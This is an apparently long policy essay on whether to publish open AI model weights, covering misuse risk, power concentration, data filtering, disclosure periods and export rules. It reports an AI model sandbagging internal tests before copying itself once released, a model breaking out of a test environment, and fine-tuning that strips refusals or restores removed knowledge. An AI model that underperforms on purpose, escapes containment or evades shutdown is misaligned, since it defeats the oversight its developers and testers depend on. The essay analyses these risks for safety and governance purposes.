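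An invention could end civilisation even if it were harder to use than the imaginary bomb. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last no more than a few years. An open-weight model that could do the work of some of those five people would bring that situation closer, if such a disease is possible at all.

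Persuading people to be less destructive would help little. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because one person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Secrecy is at best a temporary fix, since others can make the same discovery. That leaves policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt, and a global authority able to deal with states that refuse to police their citizens. He describes a world where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyzes the recordings and alerts officials. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output.

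So the surest defence against the worst kind of misuse could itself be a power-concentration catastrophe. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology could end political progress, because it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. People who fear concentrated power therefore have their own reason to keep the most dangerous abilities out of circulation.

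Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and does not claim that the surveillance would be worth it overall. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. The history of bioterrorism supports his doubt so far, though most of it predates capable AI. Ćirković would rather identify in advance which lines of research lead to dangerous inventions and avoid them, although he accepts that the surveillance might be necessary in an unlucky world. For AI, this could mean leaving virology out of the training data, though hacking skill is harder to leave out.

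Bostrom also argues against waiting for a warning before building such a surveillance system, because building it would take years and the warning might come only hours or days before the damage. Governments accepted for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet achieved only limited disarmament. He suggests having the system ready but mostly unused, and requiring several independent parties to all consent before anyone can use it. He admits this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism". Under the power-concentration definition, building it could be worse than any release it guards against.

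### Which mistake can be undone

"Irreversible" means something different for a release than for a takeover. Nobody can recall published weights, but the danger from them can still shrink as defences improve, as it did in the lag model. A takeover is unlikely, and nobody knows whether it would last, but a regime with an obedient AI army may grow harder to remove every year.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers hold back some models "at least initially", because the models may become safe to publish once society is more resilient. Waiting makes sense if the developer will learn something in the meantime. Suppose the rise in misuse risk in the example is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 points, and a test can show which. The average is still 0.3, so publishing now gains 30,000 on average in the mixed calculation.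 If the developer waits for the result and publishes only if the rise is 0.1 points, the gain is 90,000 half the time and zero otherwise, or 45,000 on average.

Waiting also reduces the protection that release would give, so it is worthwhile only if the delay removes less than a quarter of that protection. If protection halves with every six months of lag, as in the earlier model, the wait can last about two and a half months. A year-long test would therefore take too long if the model is meant as a counterweight to the leading companies, though it might still be worth waiting for if the model were mainly useful for keeping offices independent of their suppliers.

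The calculation also depends on the test working. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* worried that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly in internal tests and then start copying itself after publication. If so, a reassuring test result would be weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

Waiting is less useful if the developer may later be unable or unwilling to publish the weights. A government can forbid publication, and a company that has become dominant during the wait has little reason to give its advantage away. The developer also gains nothing by waiting if another company publishes an equal model next month. Waiting is most valuable to a developer that is well ahead of every open model, doesn't yet threaten to dominate anyone, and can name the test or defence it is waiting for.

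### When the most optimistic developer decides

If several companies could publish equally dangerous models, a release requires only one of them to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this makes harmful releases too likely even if every company cares only about the common good. Each company estimates the value of release with some random error, and the one that overestimates it most publishes.

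With N companies, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − Fᴺ, where F is the chance that a given company correctly judges the release harmful. The table assumes that the companies' errors in judging the harm follow a bell curve, and that the actual harm equals one standard deviation of those errors.

| Companies able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
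| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

Real developers read the same benchmarks and often the same safety papers, so their errors are partly shared, and ten companies may behave more like three or four independent ones. The model also omits their commercial motives, which could make matters worse.

The curse can also apply to those who withhold, but less often, because a company that keeps its own weights private cannot stop the others from publishing. The reverse problem arises when any one of several parties can block a release, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If four agencies must all approve a release that would do as much good as the one in the table does harm, there is a 50% chance that at least one wrongly refuses. A government that wants several independent safety reviews should consider this risk before giving every reviewer a veto.

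If only one company has the ability, the curse doesn't arise in either direction, but nobody corrects the company's mistakes. Those mistakes may not be random, because the company profits from keeping the model to itself. The curse could also apply to seizing power. Among several people who could use AI to take over a country and sincerely believe it would be best, the one with the highest opinion of his own rule is the most likely to try.

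Bostrom and his co-authors cite a case that closely resembles the dispute over open weights. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. The staff thought secrecy let a security elite run nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny, and that ending this justified the risk that they might help countries that wanted the bomb. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

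They propose that companies act alone less often. A company could share its evidence with the others, defer to a majority vote, or ask how good a release would look if everybody else had already judged it harmful. In their model, where good and bad initiatives are equally likely beforehand, one of two companies should act only if its estimate exceeds zero by about half a typical error, and one of four only if the margin is a full typical error. A narrow win like the one in the mixed calculation would not be enough. American microbiologists cooperated in this way in 1974, when they paused some genetic research until a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines the next year.

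*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support conformity. Many advances came from people most of their contemporaries opposed, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have deferred too much for other reasons.

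The danger of concentrated power raises another objection, because deferring to existing institutions is bad advice if a small group has captured them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the procedure may be biased. A vote among the few companies able to publish would also leave out almost everyone affected. Bostrom and colleagues consider including those people in the vote, which is close to Greenblatt's suggestion of a citizens' assembly.

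### How the calculation misleads

All the probabilities in the example are invented, and careful work would not make them much more reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is hard to estimate how a system will change risk after release, because so much depends on the circumstances. If the harm and the protection in the mixed calculation could each be three times too high or too low, the result could range from 230,000 against release to 330,000 in favour. Reporting only the middle figure of 30,000 in favour would hide that range.

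Measuring the danger and the protection against different baselines can also decide the result. In the water-utility example, the danger was six times as large when measured against web search as when measured against the best open model. Multiplying the 0.3 points by six and leaving the protection unchanged would turn a net benefit from release into a net loss of 420,000. Some rules leave out one side. *Beyond the Binary* holds that developers must never publish a model they cannot release safely. That rule is simple to apply, but it gives the loss of self-government no weight unless the test of safety includes the danger of concentrated power.

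The people who do these calculations usually have something to gain. According to The Decoder, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the July dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power. Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay found it suspicious that companies and employees with large equity stakes all seemed to think that open models meant doom. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the open-weight developer Z.AI helped write, lists the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights and repeats the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. Any of these people may be right, but each could choose inputs that look reasonable and still produce the answer that benefits them financially.

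A developer could let someone with no stake in the decision choose the inputs before anyone works out the result. It could also publish the value at which its answer changes. In the example, a company that wanted to release its model would have to say that the permanent loss of self-government is worse than 12.5 million deaths. People who know nothing about AI could disagree with that judgment.

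## Choosing a form of release

Besides publishing a model's weights immediately or keeping them private, a developer can publish them later, publish a version trained without the most dangerous material, or give selected outsiders full access without publishing anything. Each option removes some danger and gives up some protection, and how much of each depends on whether the concern is mass misuse or concentrated power.

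### Letting defenders go first

Richard Ngo favours a fixed disclosure period if open models catch up. A developer would let defenders use the model, perhaps through its own servers, before publishing the weights. Ngo credits the idea to the researcher Sam Marks and compares it to disclosure in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later. Google's Project Zero team, for example, usually gives the maker 90 days.

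Ngo would start the period when open models seem about to match or overtake closed ones. He doesn't say how long it should last, but he wants a fixed length because red tape and special interests could otherwise drag the process out. According to Ngo, Marks would leave the length open.

People who fear concentrated power have another reason to want a fixed end to the period. A government that could keep extending it could use a safety rule to keep a model from its opponents. But with a fixed end, the weights come out on the agreed day even if the defences aren't ready.

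Ngo's trigger would also lead developers and regulators to disagree about whether open models had caught up, because estimates of the lag differ so much. A trigger tied to one ability, such as clearly beating every public model at writing laboratory procedures, would be easier to check. It would also cover a model that is ordinary in general but unusually good at something dangerous.

How much a 90-day disclosure period would achieve depends on how long defences take. In the earlier model of the lag, an open model that has fully caught up creates 50 points of danger if defences take a year, and waiting 90 days cuts this to 28. If defences take four years, the same wait cuts the danger only from 200 to 176. In both cases, it also cuts the open model's protection as a counterweight from 100 to 71. A hospital that needs 60 days to install a fix would benefit from the period. But Amodei wrote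 in the July reply published by Anthropic that defence against engineered viruses is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". A disclosure period therefore suits hacking much better than biology.

Developers can also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that starts with partial access can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the full release. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper also mentions split deployment, in which the developer publishes some of a model's layers and runs the rest on its own servers. He says that making such models secure, efficient and competitive is still an open problem. Users would need the developer for every answer, so a split model would give them little more protection from a monopolist than a closed one.

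### Leaving knowledge out before training

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Teaching it afterwards to refuse dangerous questions leaves that knowledge in place. Casper says the best safeguards added after pretraining resist at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is a small adjustment to the weights. With data filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents before pretraining, so the model never learns from them.

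O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering text related to biological threats out of a model's training data. They searched every document for terms on a blocklist, and more than 90% of the documents passed. A strict version of the filter removed all the rest, while a milder version used a small AI model to recheck some of them and restore those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

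They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, and no better than chance on one set of questions about biological threats. The researchers tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added later. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those added safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This is useful because honest users often fine-tune open models.

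The models were weaker than others of their size, and the questions were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that fine-tuning on this scale costs less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the main obstacle. The public dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would probably require rarer expertise.

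Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the missing data is easy to get. They trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and left out viral proteins. The models, especially the larger ones, got worse at work on viral proteins but stayed about as good at everything else. Fine-tuning on the held-back sequences restored the lost ability, even in the largest model, for about $80 of computing. A filter's protection therefore depends mainly on how hard the missing data is to get.

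A newer method aims to make filters stronger by removing single tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this method using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, ended up as poor at medicine as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

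*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) went further than filtering by adjusting the weights at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In the smallest model tested, undoing this took three times as much medical text as undoing a filter alone. In the largest, which had about a billion parameters, it took 20 times as much, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, roughly the length of 20 novels. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token-level filtering had also disappeared by the end of the longest test. The gap with filtering alone grew with model size, which is more encouraging, though nobody has checked whether this continues in models hundreds of times larger.

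Most people who might misuse a published model have neither the data nor the skill to restore what a filter removed. But Tse and colleagues point out that one person who modifies a model can pass it on to many users. The developer therefore has to worry about the most capable person willing to share a modified copy, not the average attacker.

### Why virology is easier to remove than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. They doubt that it works for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. The details of a dangerous virus are precise knowledge, but Casper and colleagues find that filtering has worked better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics, so a developer may have to remove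 most of virology to remove the dangerous part. A hospital laboratory would notice that loss, though someone who wants help with programming wouldn't. The result also depends on how carefully the developer filters, since OpenAI's filtering apparently had little effect on gpt-oss.

Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary programming, and Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. A filter on the pretraining text also doesn't apply to the later stage of training, when GLM-5.3 improved so much at hacking.

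A filtered model can still use information in a document that it reads, so the documents also need protection. O'Brien and colleagues see this ability as a benefit for closed models, because a company could connect the model to a restricted library for trusted customers only. The same arrangement might work with published weights. A vaccine institute could run the filtered model with its own library and lose less from the filtering than other users.

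Filtering also worries people who fear value lock-in. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that methods used to keep bomb-making instructions out of a model can also keep out history or political opinions. They cite reports that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" material before training, and research in which Western models gave censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese because the Chinese government had shaped much of their training text.

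Perplexity could remove DeepSeek's refusals because the model still knew the answers. Knowledge a model never learned is harder to add, and a method like Glarou and Jaggi's could make it harder still on any subject a government disliked. But books about the Tiananmen Square massacre are easy to find outside China, whereas data on making pathogens is scarce, so outsiders could correct a censored model more easily than a terrorist could repair a filtered one. A developer can reduce suspicion of censorship by publishing a list of the subjects it removed. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the frontier developers who mentioned filtering in 2025 did not say precisely what they had removed, how much, or whether it had worked.

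### Modules that a developer can delete

A company that filters its training data has to train twice to get one model with virology knowledge and another without it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between Anthropic and AE Studio, describes a way to get both from a single training run.

A developer can add a small extra module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. Ordinary text trains the main network. The virology module learns from all text about virology, while the main network learns from only some of it. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete after training. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, one run produced a model with 16 possible combinations of modules. Training five separately filtered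 models would have cost five times as much.

The models without a module performed much like models never trained on that module's subject. The method did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology text in the training data, but with this method, much of what the model learned from that text still ended up in the virology module. This could be an advantage, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

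The evidence on later fine-tuning is thinner. The models resisted it about as well as filtered ones, but Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect more data would bring back part of the knowledge. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 560 times that size. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the later stages of training. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could delete a skill learned through practice, like GLM-5.3's.

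Amodei mentioned this research in July as a promising way to make open models safer. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

If the method works on full-size models, a developer could publish weights and still follow Forethought's plan for sharing abilities. It could publish a model without its hacking module and give the complete version to people who secure critical systems. But the developer would also keep the complete version. Keeping it would give the developer little power over anyone if the public copy lacked only virology, but if the public copy lacked hacking or AI research, the developer would have the exclusive access that Forethought fears.

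### Access without publication

A developer can let outside researchers fine-tune a private model and examine its internals, which would provide much of the research benefit of open weights. Asawa and Gonzalez complain that companies currently decide who gets access, what they may study and when the access ends. They want rules that take these decisions away from the companies. But such rules would not bind a government. Under the June order against Fable 5, a vetted researcher from abroad would have lost access like everyone else.

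Several independent bodies could each hold a copy of the weights, so that no single decision would cut everyone off. But each extra copy is another that could be stolen, and a stolen model is about as hard to recall as a published one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years each holder has a 20% chance of losing its copy to a political or commercial decision and a 2% chance of having it stolen.

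| Number of holders | Chance that all lose access | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 18% |

Three holders look better than ten because they remove nearly all the danger of a shutdown with a third of the theft risk. This calculation assumes the holders are independent, but one government could order three universities in its country to shut down the model on the same day. The holders should therefore be in different countries, though a government that treats AI as a military asset may not allow that.

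Asawa and Gonzalez propose public-interest institutions as a middle ground between secrecy and unrestricted release. They compare this approach to patents, which give an inventor temporary protection in exchange for publishing the invention, and to medicine, where a company develops a drug but outsiders help judge whether it is safe. The institutions would do frontier research themselves and train people who could advise governments. Asawa and Gonzalez say that today's leading labs had similar aims until the cost of research made them turn to investors. To avoid a repeat, they want governments, industry and philanthropists to fund the institutions permanently.

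An institution with several funders could stay open if one of them left. But an institution that studies other companies' models depends on those companies, and one that trains its own needs billions of dollars. The funders could also agree on what the institution should not publish.

For ordinary customers, having a model that keeps working is more important than being able to see inside it. A contract could oblige a supplier to keep a model available for several years, or to give a year's notice before changing its terms. That would help against a supplier that wants to raise its prices, since breaking the contract would cost it money. It would not have helped in June, because a contract doesn't entitle a company to ignore a government order.

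Software buyers sometimes use escrow, in which a third party holds a program's code and hands it over if the supplier goes out of business. A similar deposit of weights could let a hospital's hosting company keep running a model after its developer stopped supporting it. The third party would have to keep the weights as secure as the developer does, and a government could still order it not to hand them over.

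### Checks before an irreversible step

Developers have to make some of these choices before pretraining. A developer that first considers publication after pretraining can still delay the release, but it can't filter the pretraining data or add modules without starting again. Tse and colleagues add that the thresholds for extra precautions should be stricter for an open model than for a closed one, because few controls remain after publication to limit the effects of a mistake.

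Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should give outside testers a version without refusals and let them fine-tune it. The testers should report how much money, data and expertise it would take to restore a missing ability. Reporting only that the model resisted a test is much less useful, because the result depends on how hard the testers tried. They should also test whether the model can work unaided, cover its own costs and evade shutdown. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they examine because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse.

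Before it sees the test results, the developer should write down which public models it will use as a baseline, and it should measure any protection it claims against the same baseline. It should also name the result that would stop the release and the person who must act on it. OpenAI published gpt-oss although it clearly beat other open models on one test of laboratory knowledge. A stopping condition based on that test would at least have forced the company to defend its decision in public. A delay also needs a condition for ending it, such as a date on which the developer must either publish the weights or explain its findings, because otherwise a temporary precaution can become a permanent monopoly.

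After publication, researchers can try to identify which models descend from the released one and whether anybody has restored what the developer removed. Casper suggests marking individual copies so that people can trace them. Most private copies will go undetected. Finding a dangerous version doesn't remove it from anyone's computer, but hosting companies can stop offering it, and the next developer will know not to rely on the same filter.

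A developer can combine the options, for example by filtering virology out of the training data, giving defenders 90 days with the finished model and then publishing its weights. In the table, each option is assessed on its own, for a model near the frontier.

| Form of release | Danger of mass misuse it removes | Protection against concentrated power it keeps | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
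| Immediate full publication | None | All that the model can give | Nobody |
| Fixed disclosure period of about 90 days | Much of the hacking danger if defenders act quickly, little of the biological danger | All of the independence after the wait, and part of the counterweight | The developer or a government until publication, then nobody |
| Publication after filtering | Much of the biological danger while the missing data is hard to get, little of the hacking danger | Nearly all, unless the filter also removes history or politics | Nobody |
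| Publication without sensitive modules | Perhaps as much as filtering in biology, unproven for hacking | Most if only virology is missing, much less if the developer alone keeps hacking or AI research | Nobody for the public part, the developer for the rest |
| Split deployment | Some, because the developer can monitor use | Little | The developer or its government |
| Full access for vetted researchers | Most, unless the weights leak | A better chance of finding hidden loyalties, no independence for customers | The developer or its government |
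| Copies held by several independent bodies | Most, but each copy adds a risk of theft | A check on exclusive access, if the holders are in different countries | Each holder's own government |
| Public research institutions | Most, if they keep dangerous models private | Independent expertise for governments, little competition | Funders, and the companies whose models they study |
| Contracts for continued service | Most, because the safeguards stay in place | Some independence from the supplier, none from its government | A government, or a supplier willing to pay damages |
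| Fully closed | Most misuse by outsiders | Almost none | The developer or its government |

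## Writing rules when other countries can release

A government can make rules for every developer in its territory, but it has little authority over developers abroad, whose published weights anyone can download.

### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model released until then. According to ifeng's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), Moonshot also published a technical report, some of its training software and a licence setting the model's terms of use.

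Moonshot AI conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports results from two outside testers. Vals AI ranked K3 second, behind Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Artificial Analysis found it comparable to the slightly older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

An American law against publishing such a model would have bound Meta and Nvidia but not Moonshot. In the eleven days between the announcement and the release, Washington could only have asked Beijing to step in, and on the second of those days Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Washington might have slowed Moonshot earlier by limiting its access to chips or to American models. But Moonshot says that new methods made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's.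 With that gain, a lab could lose 60% of its chips and still do as well as it would have with all of them and the old methods.

### Banning or exposing domestic use

A ban on using Chinese models would affect American businesses. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen and that DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. A federal website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

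As Amodei argued in July, a ban would do little to stop criminals. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). A ban would also deprive American firms of their cheapest alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, though American open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron could partly replace it.

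Some officials worry instead that American companies will come to depend on Chinese AI. That worry is reasonable for a company that needs every new version, but weights it has already downloaded will keep working whatever Beijing does. The disclosure rule that the administration was considering in November would make companies list on their websites the Chinese models they use. The rule would take little effort to follow and would leave the choice of model to the company, but it might push cautious firms back to the large suppliers of closed models.

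### Testing open and closed models alike

Mandatory tests before release would apply to domestic developers and any foreign company that wants to do business in the country. Testers could find a dangerous ability while the developer could still filter it out or delay the release. For example, K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, which a government would want to know before anyone published the weights. But a foreign developer that doesn't need the country's market can publish the weights at home without taking the tests.

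Testing costs fall hardest on small companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests cost $3 million and take two months. The $3 million is 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 15% for one that earns $20 million. Exempting models well behind the frontier, as Amodei proposes, would spare most startups but not a small company with an excellent model, which is the kind of competitor a monopolist fears most. The government could pay for the tests, but the small company would still lose the two months.

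The testing agency would also gain power over who publishes. Two people told CNBC that in July the White House began dictating which organisations could use the newest closed models (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that it approves companies' releases. Like a disclosure period, a testing law should therefore have a deadline, after which the developer may publish unless the agency persuades a court that the model is dangerous.

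### Limiting chips

The United States already bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented them in data centres elsewhere, including Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*). Data centres that serve such companies must identify who uses the chips, and buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a US licence (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

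Whether this works depends on enforcement. The department said in early 2025 that it would not enforce the previous rule, and it did not replace that rule until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. The new rule also exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance owns TikTok, and both develop leading AI models, so a broad reading of the exemption could undo much of the rule.

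Chinese labs publish most of the best open models, so the rule, if it works, lengthens the lag between closed and open models. In the earlier model of the lag, with defences that take 24 months, lengthening the lag from four months to six cuts the danger from 69 to 56 and the protection from 63 to 50. The rule does not affect models that are already public.

Chip limits do the most to address Amodei's main worry, that an authoritarian army will have a better model and keep it secret. But they also concentrate power in American hands. A Brazilian company that wants to run an open model on its own advanced chips, to avoid depending on an American supplier, now needs the American government's permission to buy them.

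### Acting against distillation

A company that copies a closed model by distillation has to send it a great many requests. The model's developer can look for suspicious accounts and close them, even if the customer is abroad. The government can add penalties later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but by November the administration had not punished any Chinese AI company.

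Distillation probably shortens the lag, so stopping it would give defenders somewhat more time. Stopping it would also protect closed firms' profits and remove a cheap way for newcomers to catch up. Critics told Axios that distillation is standard in AI development, and that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain about copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. A rule against false identities and thousands of coordinated accounts would stop industrial-scale copying without punishing a startup that trains a small model on a few answers from a large one.

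### Duties on hosting sites

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. One candidate is companies that store or run models for other people. A government could order Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model, but Alibaba runs a similar site in China and people can pass copies to each other, so removal would mostly inconvenience honest users.

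Requiring cloud companies to check who rents enough hardware to run the largest models would do more. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so most people who want to use it have to rent machines. These checks would not cover small models, which people can run at home.

Amazon and Microsoft already have departments that check customers, but many of the small hosts that keep open models cheap do not. If hosts had to check every customer, some of the small ones would close. Requiring checks only for large rentals, and letting hosts keep the records unless a court orders otherwise, would lower costs and limit what the government can learn about who uses which model.

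### The law in December 2026

| Rules | Open-weight models covered | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with lighter duties for open ones unless they pose systemic risk | With systemic risk, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure | In force |
| US testing framework | None from US companies | Nothing | Voluntary |
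| Chinese export list | Models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with at least 2 trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten for certain abilities | Register before export, and later get a licence | Registration in force, list still a draft |

Under the EU Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that the Act should have required more openness about datasets in return for the lighter duties. That openness would also help outsiders search a model for hidden loyalties.

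The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. K3's size does not show whether it crossed the threshold, because the model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or blocks of parameters, for each token. A lab that trains more efficiently can therefore build a more capable model without reaching the threshold. For open models, the EU's voluntary code of practice concentrates on safeguards before release, according to *Beyond the Binary*. The Commission can fine a developer or order a model withdrawn from the European market.

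US federal law has no equivalent. An order that President Trump signed in June lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. In August the White House described the tests to leading AI companies. The tests cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and companies submit models voluntarily, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The White House may include open models later if their abilities jump, but it does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check which models it covers. Exempting open models spares their developers the testing that closed rivals face, but it also means that open-weight releases, which can't be undone, get the least scrutiny.

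Beijing encourages open releases but is also considering limits on them. In the speech that praised open source, Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and Webster thinks the government had not decided how to balance the two (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Earlier that month, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, partly because of concern about American models such as Mythos, according to The Straits Times (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026).

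On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. K3 exceeds the parameter threshold for model weights described in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), but the proposal exempts technology that is already public. A successor of the same size would need a licence. Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports the ministry's assurance that developers who publish their technology openly will get a licence almost as soon as they apply.

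DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to state television and quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply but was not doing so. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the list was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

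### Whether restraint hands the field to others

Opponents of strict rules argue that if one country stops its developers from publishing model weights, those developers will lose users to competitors elsewhere and the dangerous models will appear anyway. K3's release is evidence for the second claim. If Washington had forbidden American companies to publish a model as good as K3 in the summer of 2026, criminals would still have had K3. Other countries would have had fewer suppliers to choose from, and more of the models they adapted would have come from companies that must follow Beijing's rules on political content.

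But the argument depends on other countries' developers publishing regardless, and Chinese companies have become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. The companies' motives are mixed, since Beijing increasingly regards hacking ability as a strategic asset, according to an analyst Ding and Anderson quote. Criminals still can't get a model withheld for that reason, but the Chinese state may have it.

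Governments have a better reason to cooperate on biology, because an engineered virus would spread to the country that published the model. Suppose two countries can each publish a model that would help someone make such a virus. A country loses 1 unit of business if it removes the virology from its model. If either country publishes an unfiltered model, both suffer 12 units of expected harm, since a terrorist needs only one such model. The table shows the first country's loss.

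| First country's choice | The other filters | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 13 |
| Don't filter | 12 | 12 |

If both countries filter, neither gains by stopping. The first country should filter even if it is unsure about the other, as long as the chance that the other filters exceeds the loss from filtering divided by the harm, here one in twelve. With five other countries, each 80% likely to filter independently, the chance that all of them do is 33%, which is still above that threshold. Hacking is different because filtering it out also makes a model worse at programming. If that loss were 10 units, the first country would need to be more than 83% sure that the others would filter. So the objection to unilateral restraint is strong for hacking and weak for virology.

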